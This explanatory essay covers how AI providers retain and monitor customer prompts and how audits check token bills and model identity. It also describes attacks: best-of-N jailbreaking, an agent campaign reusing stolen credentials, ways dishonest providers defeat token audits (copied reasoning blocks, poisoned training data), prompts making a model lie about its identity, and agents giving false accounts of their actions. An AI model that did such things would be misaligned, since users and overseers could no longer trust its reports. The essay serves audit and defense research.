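Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all prompts and responses for 30 days for its "Mythos-class" models, its most capable tier, which includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company wanted the data to help spot new kinds of cyberattack and said it wouldn't train on it. Customers with zero data retention had to turn retention on to use these models.

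On Bedrock, the setting was called "provider_data_share". InfoQ (2026) reports that the models were available there for three days before Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ advised teams that had turned the setting on to restore the zero-retention default, because the setting applied to their whole account.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test for AI models and did not want to expose its private questions. Part of the difficulty for banks and other regulated firms was that adding Anthropic as a holder of sensitive data meant notifying their customers and reworking contracts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic had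 predicted in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the two companies differed over who holds the evidence. By his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert.

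In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets the customer store the text in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems monitor it. Anthropic said it had worked on the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1.

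This interim arrangement is hard to reconcile with the safety argument. Anthropic had said that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, then agreed to forgo this storage for months for some of its largest customers. It may have judged that these customers were low risk, or that checks on single requests would be enough for a while. Commercial pressure is another obvious explanation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to go public. The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

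EFS entered public beta on 23 November. The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer now stores the data.

### The case for keeping text and the case against

A system that keeps no record of requests after answering them cannot detect a pattern across them. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Each version may look like just an odd question unless it is seen alongside the others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The use of a stolen API key can also be missed without such a record, because each of the thief's requests can look ordinary.

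None of this shows that 30 days is the right period, and as Help Net Security points out, Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. The thieves who took the METR researcher's key used it for three weeks, so 30 days of text would have covered the whole theft and seven days would have covered a third of it. But a patient attacker could spread the work over two months. Neither company says in its announcement how many attacks missed by single-request checks were found in stored text, though that number would settle most of the argument.

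Storing text puts privacy at risk because an intruder can steal it and a court can demand it. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Lawyers, drug-safety teams and banks also work under rules about who may see certain documents, so they can be in breach if an outsider merely reads one. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe or published an independent audit of its design.

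Detection is a good reason for someone to keep text for several weeks, but a much weaker reason for the developer to keep it, because software can scan the text in the customer's account. Customer storage still leaves some privacy risk, because a company that previously had zero data retention and kept no prompts of its own now has a 30-day archive that an intruder could steal or a court could order it to produce.

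Storing the text is cheap too. If every hour were as busy as the one that cost Northlight $21.11, 30 days of text would cost roughly 32 cents a month to store, compared with about $15,000 for using the model over those 30 days. Anthropic told Metz it expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", though reading the data for scans would cost extra.

### Where the text goes on each cloud

If Northlight used a Claude model with EFS, a request would go through five steps:

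1. The model answers, and the usual checks on single requests run.
2. The provider's system writes the encrypted text to Northlight's storage and deletes its temporary copies.
3. Monitoring software scans the stored text for patterns across requests.
4. If the software finds one, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts.
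5. Northlight's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which has the monitoring metadata but not the text.

The company that runs the second and third steps depends on where the customer buys the model:

| Route to Claude | Who holds retained text without EFS | Arrangement with EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform (Anthropic's own API) | Anthropic | Text goes to the customer's storage |
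| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Text goes to the customer's storage |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS runs the safeguards, and the data stays within AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google runs the safeguards, and the data stays within Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Not yet available |

The two AWS routes differ in which company holds the text. AWS has promised zero data retention to EFS-eligible Bedrock customers until 31 December 2026. After that, it will keep all their traffic to these models for up to 30 days for automated checks.

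EFS covers only some of what a customer does. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that on the Claude Platform EFS applies to ordinary Messages API requests but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of those sessions until the customer deletes them. If Northlight ran its rebooking assistant on that service, Anthropic would hold the record of what the agent did, even though Northlight had set up EFS.

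Exame also reports that the stored data is in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly, but Abdullahi writes that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts. If both are right, Northlight would presumably have to look up the transcript identifier in its own logs or use a tool that decrypts the records. The lookup works only if Northlight has been logging. Without its own logs or a decryption tool, Northlight could receive an alert about a conversation that it stores but cannot read.

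OpenAI's arrangements also depend on what the company has approved for each customer:

| OpenAI arrangement | Where the text is | Whether OpenAI's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's page on data controls sets no general bar |
| ZDR | Nowhere, once OpenAI has served the request | No |
| ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | No |
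| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, if a classifier flags the text | Yes |

Under every arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that they can be reviewed manually. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models and customers after written notice. A customer that relies on ZDR for compliance could therefore find that the next model is available only with Private Retention.

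Google Cloud keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform for up to 90 days unless the customer opts out. It does not encrypt them with customers' keys, and authorised employees may assess flagged prompts.

A customer that holds the keys still has to let the monitoring software use them, because the software can't scan text it can't decrypt. But the customer can stop access and gets a record of it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a related feature in which the customer's cloud audit log records every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. Such a log may not show how many records someone read, though. Many systems, including OpenAI's customer-key service, use envelope encryption, in which the customer's master key unlocks data keys that in turn unlock the records. One logged use of the master key could unlock a single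 conversation or thousands, depending on how much each data key covers.

### Whether a customer could delete the evidence

Suppose a Northlight employee uses the assistant to plan a break-in and has administrator rights over the EFS storage. He would want to delete or change the relevant files before the software scans them. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans, so the employee may have time to do this.

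The published descriptions don't establish whether a customer can remove stored records unnoticed. Anthropic's announcement gives customers control of storage, keys, access policies and audit logging, but neither it nor press accounts of the November documentation explain whether Anthropic or the cloud platform would notice a missing or altered file. An integrity check in the protected format, which is likely but unconfirmed, would make a convincing edit difficult but would not stop anyone from deleting a whole file. OpenAI's page on data controls requires PSP customers to meet "additional technical and operational requirements", but doesn't state whether these include protection against deletion.

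This may not matter much for a large bank, which probably has write-once storage and a security team that doesn't answer to the employee. Its cloud audit log could also show the deletion. It matters a great deal if the customer as a whole is dishonest, because the same company controls the text, the keys and the audit log, and investigates the alert. According to Metz, Anthropic gets an alert too, and it could presumably suspend the account. But an alert with a category and a transcript identifier is weak evidence if the customer has deleted the transcript.

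The provider could close most of this gap by keeping a hash of every record it writes to the customer's storage. Its software could then compare the files with the hashes at each scan. At 32 bytes a hash, a provider with a billion requests a day would store 32 gigabytes of hashes a day.

### Keeping salted hashes instead of text

A provider can go further and keep only hashes of the text, while the customer keeps the text itself. Anyone who has a plain hash can try to recover the text by hashing guesses until one matches, which can take seconds for short prompts.

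Suppose Northlight's program asks about shipments using prompts that differ only in the container number. A container number has a prefix for its owner, six digits, and a check digit calculated from the rest, so each prefix allows a million numbers. If Halden's containers use 20 prefixes, there are 20 million possible prompts. A processor core that computes ten million hashes a second could try them all in two seconds and find the one that matches. An answer that can only be "yes" or "no" takes at most two guesses. A long, freely written prompt is much harder to guess, but a provider can't count on every prompt being long.

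The remedy is to hash the text together with a salt, a random number that is different for each record. When Corbel answers Northlight's request, it picks a 32-byte salt *s* and computes

c = H(s, m)

where *m* is the text. Corbel puts *c* in its log, sends *s* to Northlight with the receipt, and erases both *s* and *m*. Northlight recomputes *c* straight away, in case Corbel has hashed the wrong text, and keeps *s* and *m*.

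The value *c* is a commitment. In a dispute, Northlight can show *s* and *m* to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with Corbel's log. Northlight can't substitute a harmless prompt, because it would have to find another text and salt with the same hash. Corbel can't read the prompt from *c*, and neither can someone who steals the log. Even with a 16-byte salt, trying every value against a single guess at the text would take the same processor core about 10²⁴ years.

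The salt has to stay secret. Websites usually store a password's salt next to its hash. The salt still prevents an attacker from preparing one table of guesses to use against all users, but the attacker can test guesses against each user separately. If Corbel left *s* in its log, Halden's container numbers would be just as easy to guess as without a salt.

Corbel should also use separate salts for the prompt, the answer and each tool call. Northlight could then reveal the refused prompt to a regulator without revealing the rest of the conversation.

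An auditor can check text against a commitment but can't recover the text from it, so if Northlight loses *m* or claims to have lost it, she has only the other fields of the event record, such as the time, the key and the refusal category. A contract could treat a commitment that the customer won't open as a breach. Commitments are also useless for detection, because with a new salt each time, identical prompts give unrelated hashes and Corbel can't see that two accounts sent the same text. Corbel could find exact repeats by adding a keyed hash with its own key, but this would miss a best-of-N attacker, who changes the wording every time. Commitments therefore suit the long-term record, but the monitoring software still needs some weeks of real text.

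Whether ZDR customers would accept this depends partly on their contracts. Anthropic already keeps hashes briefly for a few features. It lists one of these, a tool that diagnoses problems with cached prompts, as compatible with ZDR, with a qualification.

### Deleting from a log that only grows

An append-only log seems to conflict with any promise to delete data after 30 days. If Corbel deleted record 2 and its hash, it could no longer produce the consistency proofs that its witnesses ask for. If it deleted the record but kept its plain hash, someone could work out a short record by hashing guesses until one matched.

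Corbel can solve this by giving each record its own encryption key. For record 2, it computes

e₂ = Enc(k₂, r₂)

a₂ = H(0, e₂)

and uses a₂ as the leaf in the Merkle tree. The tree now commits Corbel to the encrypted version. After 30 days Corbel destroys k₂, and nobody can read the record again. The leaf, the root and all the proofs stay the same. Corbel can delete e₂ as well, since the tree needs only its hash. If a copy of e₂ survives on a backup tape or at another company, it is unreadable without the key. A commitment works the same way, because destroying the salt and the text leaves a hash that nobody can connect with anything.

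Corbel has to keep the keys somewhere it can permanently delete them. A backup of the key database would undo the deletion, and so would a readable copy of the prompt in an engineer's debugging file. Giving each record its own 32-byte key adds 32 gigabytes of storage a day for a billion records. One key per customer per day would be simpler, but Corbel then couldn't erase one dispatcher's prompt without erasing all of that customer's other prompts from that day.

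Destroying the keys makes only the data Corbel encrypted unreadable. If the log stores user identifiers and refusal categories unencrypted, it will still contain personal data after the keys are destroyed. Regulators may also disagree about whether unreadable data counts as erased, which is a good reason to delete e₂ too.

The same method makes it easy to destroy evidence. An employee who can delete k₂ on the first day can erase the refused request, and the log will still pass every check. Corbel should therefore record each deletion as a new entry, with the time, the person and the rule that allowed it, and require a second person to approve any deletion before the 30 days are up. A request from a court or an investigator should suspend the 30-day limit for the records it covers.

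### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logs, although its drafters had a different problem in mind. The logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and to AI in certain regulated products. They probably wouldn't cover Northlight's rebooking assistant. But if Northlight sold Halden a tool that ranked job applicants, Northlight would be the "provider" of a high-risk system under the Act and Halden would be the "deployer". Corbel would be a supplier to Northlight.

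| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months |

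Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

These duties have not started. They were due to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

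Because of the words "under its control", where a log is stored can affect who must legally keep it. If Corbel held the only log of the hiring tool's model calls, neither Northlight nor Halden would clearly have to keep it. Moving the same records into Halden's cloud account could bring them under Halden's control, and 30 days would then be too soon to delete any record that counts as one of the system's logs. However, the Act doesn't generally require companies to keep full prompts and answers. A company could reasonably keep short event records with salted commitments for six months and delete the text after 30 days, though no court has tested that reading.

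None of the three articles requires tamper evidence or mentions hashes, signatures, witnesses or write-once storage. A provider could apparently comply by keeping its log in a text file that its own administrator can edit. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but that requirement doesn't cover insiders, such as an administrator who rewrites the company's own log.

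## Checking that the record matches the computation

A log that nobody can rewrite can still contain false entries. Suppose Corbel's log says that its largest model answered one of Northlight's requests and generated 5,574 output tokens, but a cheaper, compressed copy of the model gave the answer and generated only 2,950. Northlight has a signed receipt, witnesses have countersigned the checkpoint, and the inclusion proof succeeds. None of these checks reveals the two false claims, because Corbel entered them before it hashed the record.

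To find such an error, someone has to compare the record with the computation, or with something that depends on it.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning, before they answer. Providers usually hide the reasoning and return only the answer, sometimes with a summary, but charge for all the tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of a request to OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could read only 326, about 11 per cent of the output it paid for.

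Corbel's false entry doubles the reasoning tokens and leaves the other figures unchanged. At $15 per million output tokens, the price rises from 4.4 cents to 8.4 cents for an identical answer. Northlight can't tell from experience that the count is too high, because the amount of reasoning varies widely between subjects and styles of prompt. For heavy users, the overcharge can be large. Wang and colleagues cite a test run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They estimate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30 per cent would have added more than $12,000.

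Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Token Inflation* that publishing the reasoning could let competitors train similar models on it, help attackers get around safeguards, and reveal users' private information.

An investigator has to consider both overstated and understated token counts. An overstated count makes a customer appear to have used the model more than it did, but a provider that wants to hide a customer's usage would understate the count. Researchers have designed token audits mainly to catch overcharging.

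### Two ways to audit hidden tokens

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose that a trusted auditor check the hidden reasoning without reading most of it. If Corbel took part, the audit would work like this:

1. Corbel splits the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. For each token, it computes two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. One is for the token and the other for its block. The auditor chooses the program that computes them.
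3. Corbel hashes each pair of embeddings, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and gives the auditor the root.
4. If Northlight doubts a bill, it picks some of the blocks at random, 30 per cent by default. For a tenth of the tokens in each, Corbel has to provide the embeddings and inclusion proofs.
5. Two small neural networks score how well the tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer.

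If the scores are too low, Northlight picks another block. Corbel fails the audit only if the blocks run out before any check passes. Northlight can then ask to see the reasoning itself.

The Merkle tree prevents Corbel from billing for more tokens than it put in the tree. The scores are meant to catch filler. In tests where the filler was three times as long as the genuine reasoning, CoIn caught as many as 94.7 per cent of the inflated samples. When forged tokens made up only 10 per cent, it caught 40.1 per cent.

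The checks also wrongly flag some honest reasoning, partly because genuine reasoning contains dead ends. The token check correctly classified 82.9 per cent of clean samples, and the block check 87.9 per cent. These rates are for single checks, and honest and dishonest providers alike get several chances to pass. When Sun and colleagues gave a language model the genuine blocks that had failed the block check, it also classified 36.7 per cent of them as unrelated to the answer.

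Corbel would also lose some secrecy. With 256-token blocks, audits of honest reasoning exposed embeddings from an average of 38 per cent of the blocks. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from what an audit exposes, and recovered much of its meaning but little of its wording.

PALACE, the system that Wang and colleagues designed, needs no embeddings or proofs from the provider during an audit. It is a small language model that reads the prompt and the answer and predicts how many reasoning tokens came between them. If the prediction is far from the billed number, PALACE flags the request. A separate classifier first sorts the prompt by subject and loads a version of the model trained for that subject. Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 33 per cent of the true number. These are the results for a version with three billion parameters:

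| Subject | Correct predictions | Average error per request | Error in the total for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

PALACE's estimates are weak evidence about a single request, but its totals are more accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Over a thousand requests, it would probably expose a provider that doubled every count, but not one that added 5 per cent.

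CoIn examines more direct evidence but needs the provider's cooperation each time it runs. PALACE can run on any answer, but it learns from examples that the provider releases with their full reasoning. Both audits therefore depend on material from the provider being audited.

### How a provider could pass the audits

Hoque and colleagues attacked CoIn as a dishonest provider might. Their simplest attack was to copy genuine blocks of reasoning and add the copies to the tree. A copy has the same embeddings as the original, so it gets the same scores. By repeating the complete reasoning, they inflated the token count by an average of 1,469 per cent without failing the audit, which would turn an honest $100 bill for reasoning into $1,569.

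Exact copies are the easiest to catch, because an auditor could reject any tree with duplicate hashes. But the provider can add a few tokens to each copy, which changes the hash and barely affects the meaning. With this change, repeating the full reasoning still gave 687 per cent inflation, and repeating only the block that best matched the answer gave 985 per cent. The samples came from one public dataset and were mostly short, with two to seven blocks each. Short reasoning generally allowed more inflation relative to its length.

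The results are consistent with the 94.7 per cent detection rate, because Sun and colleagues mainly tested filler made of stray tokens and passages from other texts. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CoIn, had already noted that CoIn fails to identify repeated fragments.

The provider controls both the answer and the training data, and can use either to mislead PALACE. Rewriting answers in a longer style raised the predicted count by 30 per cent on average. Hoque and colleagues also planted the phrase "Think harder" at the start of some training answers and gave those samples inflated counts. PALACE's predictions for answers beginning with that phrase then rose by 247 per cent on average.

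Showing the customer all the reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A tokenizer might treat "shipment" as one token or as "ship" and "ment", and a provider could bill for whichever split has more tokens. Hoque and colleagues tested a third audit, which combines evidence from many requests to detect this. They overstated the token count of every tenth request by 10,000 and understated the others by 41. Over 1,000 requests the bill was 50.85 per cent too high, but the audit never raised an alarm.

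According to Hoque and colleagues, these audits all fail because they check something related to the token count, such as whether the reasoning is plausible, instead of the count itself. The provider also produces the evidence and can test it against the audit before submitting it. A better scorer would make cheating harder, but no score based on meaning can show that the model generated a block, because two blocks with the same meaning can have very different origins.

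The argument is convincing for these designs, though Hoque and colleagues say they have not shown that a robust audit is impossible. Imperfect audits could still deter cheating. When the auditor chose a new scorer after the provider had submitted its tree, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73 per cent to at most 28 per cent. At that rate, a provider that cheated thousands of customers would run a considerable risk of being caught. But an investigator who needs the count for one request needs evidence that the provider can't produce alone.

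### Tests for a substituted model

A false model name can be harder to find than a false count, because the customer may not know what the answer should look like. The provider might use a smaller model, or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several tests that an outside customer could run.

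| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | A hidden instruction to claim another identity often worked, and honest answers rarely gave the size or version correctly |
| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | 49 to 52 per cent accuracy at telling quantised models from originals, which is no better than guessing |
| Compare many answers statistically with the genuine model's | No better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy |
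| Compare scores on standard benchmarks | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and its quantised copy 77.8 |
| Compare the probabilities that the model gave each token | The strongest signal, but many providers don't return them and the tester needs a copy of the model |

A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some companies appear to sell one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models, and found evidence at some of their endpoints consistent with false claims about which model was running. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites measurements in which 45.8 per cent of shadow-API endpoints failed a model identity check. One endpoint was sold as GPT-5, but its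 answers matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

Zhang and colleagues designed a test called IRIS for gateways that substitute the model on only some requests. It asks for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. IRIS learns which answers are unusual for the genuine model, then counts how often they occur. If unusual answers make up a share α of the genuine model's output, a share q of the substitute's and a share f of the gateway's, the estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is

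ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

Suppose the genuine model gives an unusual answer 5 per cent of the time and the substitute does so 45 per cent of the time. If 17 per cent of the gateway's answers are unusual, then the share of requests that went to the substitute is ε = (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.3, or about 30 per cent.

In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected a 30 per cent substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work. The tester also needs a trusted source of the genuine model.

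IRIS then compared real providers that claimed to serve the same model, and flagged 14 of the 15 pairs as different. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to quantisation and to differences in the low-level software that runs the model. A measurable difference alone is therefore poor evidence of fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes a similar point about settings. Honest providers choose their own default instructions, limits on unlikely words, and temperature (which controls how random the output is), usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a provider with one reference installation can mistake the effects of these settings for a different model.

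Errors can also make the computation differ from the record. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented its system from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. Anthropic's logs could have named the right model on every line during those weeks, even though the computation was wrong.

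### Recomputing the answer with the same seed

Repeating the computation would be the most direct check, but a model usually gives a different answer each time because it selects tokens partly at random. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeat the random choices too. Computers generate random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If Corbel records the seed, an auditor with her own copy of the model can work out which token the original should have selected at each step.

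The model gives each possible next token a score. A common sampling method adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total:

z = score + T × noise

where T is the temperature. The auditor runs the trusted copy on the prompt and the recorded answer. At each position she finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the total of the token in Corbel's record:

δ = z(expected token) − z(recorded token)

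Suppose the assistant is telling a dispatcher about a container, and T is 1:

| Possible next word | Score | Noise from the seed | Total | δ if Corbel's record has this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0 |
| delayed | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| lost | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Suppose the auditor expects "late" but the record shows "delayed". Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which might explain the mismatch because the two words' totals are close. Rounding is very unlikely to explain "lost". Token-DiFR averages δ, the gap between the totals, over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The auditor can also process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

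Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. A 4-bit model stores each number in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a random sample from the 4-bit model scores higher than a random honest sample, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter version of AUC, which considers only thresholds that flag at most about 1 per cent of honest samples.

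Even when a test has an AUC of 0.999, many of its alarms can be false. Suppose Corbel uses the 4-bit model for 10 answers in every 1,000, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of honest answers raise an alarm. She will catch nearly all 10, but the other 990 will raise about 10 false alarms, so about half of her alarms will be wrong. The overall alarm rate is better evidence, because about 2 per cent of answers will raise an alarm, when she would expect 1 per cent if every answer were honest.

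Smaller changes take more text to detect. In two of the models, detecting compression of only the model's working memory of the conversation took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the third, a small rise in temperature was hard to distinguish from legitimate variation across different chips. One legitimate software package differed from the reference about as much as the compressed memory did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. An auditor has to decide beforehand which differences are acceptable. The three models had at most 30 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models by having one program draft tokens for the main model to check.

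Sharing the seed makes cheating much harder. A simpler test measures how likely the text is, on average, under the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the genuine model's, but Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the compressed model.

The auditor needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the seed, the full prompt and the exact method of choosing tokens. Northlight has only its own part of the prompt, and Corbel keeps its weights secret. Today, a customer can run the test only on models whose weights are public. At temperature zero the auditor doesn't need the seed, because there is no noise. But a dishonest provider could use the genuine model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

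Corbel could run the check on itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running it on a separate server to catch an intruder who uses the model's answers to smuggle out its weights. Checking itself would help Corbel find a bug or a break-in, but Northlight would still have to trust Corbel. A regulator or outside evaluator could run the check if Corbel gave it secure access to the weights.

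Such an evaluator could probably also verify the token count. If Corbel handed over the hidden reasoning, the evaluator should be able to detect repeated or invented blocks, because they wouldn't match the tokens the model generates with the specified seed. Corbel would have to fix the seed in advance, for example by calculating it from Northlight's random request identifier, so that it couldn't try many seeds and keep the most profitable result. The check still wouldn't show that the reasoning was necessary, because the model would really have generated the extra tokens if Corbel had told it to think at great length.

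Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that needs no seed, in which the provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit model with two tokens. But it shows only that the text and the fingerprint match. Corbel could get the text from anywhere, run it through the genuine model once and store a valid fingerprint. This would take about as much computing as Corbel was trying to save, so the method is useful against a provider cutting costs but not against one forging transcripts.

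In theory, Corbel could prove the computation without revealing its weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that discloses nothing except that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove each token for a model with seven billion parameters, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

### Attestation by the hardware

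Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software is running without having a copy of the model. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell AI chips under the name Confidential Computing. The processor can sign a statement about what is running inside. In simplified form, Corbel's statement could be

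A = Sign_chip(S, W, K, n)

where S is a hash of the software and W is a hash of the model's weights. K is the public half of a key that the software creates inside the protected area, and n is a random number that Northlight has just sent. The chip signs with a private key that its manufacturer can vouch for.

Northlight first checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number shows that the statement is not a copy of an older one. Northlight then compares S and W with the hashes it expects. If they match, a genuine chip was running that software with those weights when it signed. The software can then use its own key to sign each usage record, which connects the record to the machine that Northlight checked.

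All of this depends on knowing what the hashes should be. Cai and colleagues point out that customers need open-source software and some way to check the hash of the model. Anyone can compute the hash of a public model, but Corbel's model is secret, so Northlight could tell only that the hash had not changed. If an outside evaluator tested the model for safety and published its hash, Northlight could confirm that it was getting the version tested. Corbel would not have to release its weights, and an investigator would have far better evidence than a model name in a bill.

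Cai and colleagues measured the cost on one Nvidia H100 chip running a model with eight billion parameters:

| | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one request at a time | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |

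A busy provider would care most about the 3 per cent figure. But large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so these figures may not apply to them. In 2026, Hoque and colleagues still described the overhead at scale as an open problem.

Attestation can establish the token count only if the protected software generates the tokens. Hoque and colleagues also consider a simpler design, in which the protected software only counts the tokens and signs a receipt. That would stop a provider from inflating a bill by splitting the same visible text into more tokens. But if Corbel fed padded reasoning into the counter, it would get a valid receipt for tokens the model never generated. Hoque and colleagues discuss both designs as possible defences but did not build them.

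A correct attestation also leaves several things unchecked. The hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it works properly, so software with a bug like Anthropic's would pass. If a gateway sends half of Northlight's requests to an ordinary machine, the attested machine has no record of them, and Northlight would have to notice that those answers lacked a valid signature. Attestation can't show whether someone later left the machine's records out of the log.

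The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. That is an improvement if the manufacturer has less reason to lie about a particular customer's usage. But the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has the chip in its building and plenty of time to attack it. Anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false statements that pass every check. In a high-stakes case, an investigator would want a second kind of evidence, such as a sample of recomputed answers.

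### What each method can establish

Recomputation and attestation check the model's computation, so neither can identify who requested it. A call made with Northlight's stolen staging key would pass both checks. The checks also provide little evidence of when a request happened, since a model gives the same answer to the same prompt and seed at any time of day. Witnessed checkpoints and signed receipts are better evidence of timing.

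Recomputation can show that a particular model, given a particular prompt, would have produced the text in the record, but not that the text is true. For example, an AI agent can write a false account of its own actions.

| Method | Model | Token count | Content | Time | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log with receipts | Only what the provider claimed | Only what the provider claimed | Yes, if the customer checked the hash of the text at the time | Yes, within the gap between checkpoints | Only the credential |
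| CoIn | No | Catches some padding, but not copied blocks | Only whether the reasoning seems relevant | No | No |
| PALACE | No | A rough total over many requests | No | No | No |
| Tests that use only the model's answers | Often, if the models are very different; a mismatch can have honest causes | No | No | No | No |
| Token-DiFR, with the weights and seed | Yes, apart from very small changes | Probably, if the auditor gets the hidden reasoning | Yes, that the model would produce this text from this prompt | No | No |
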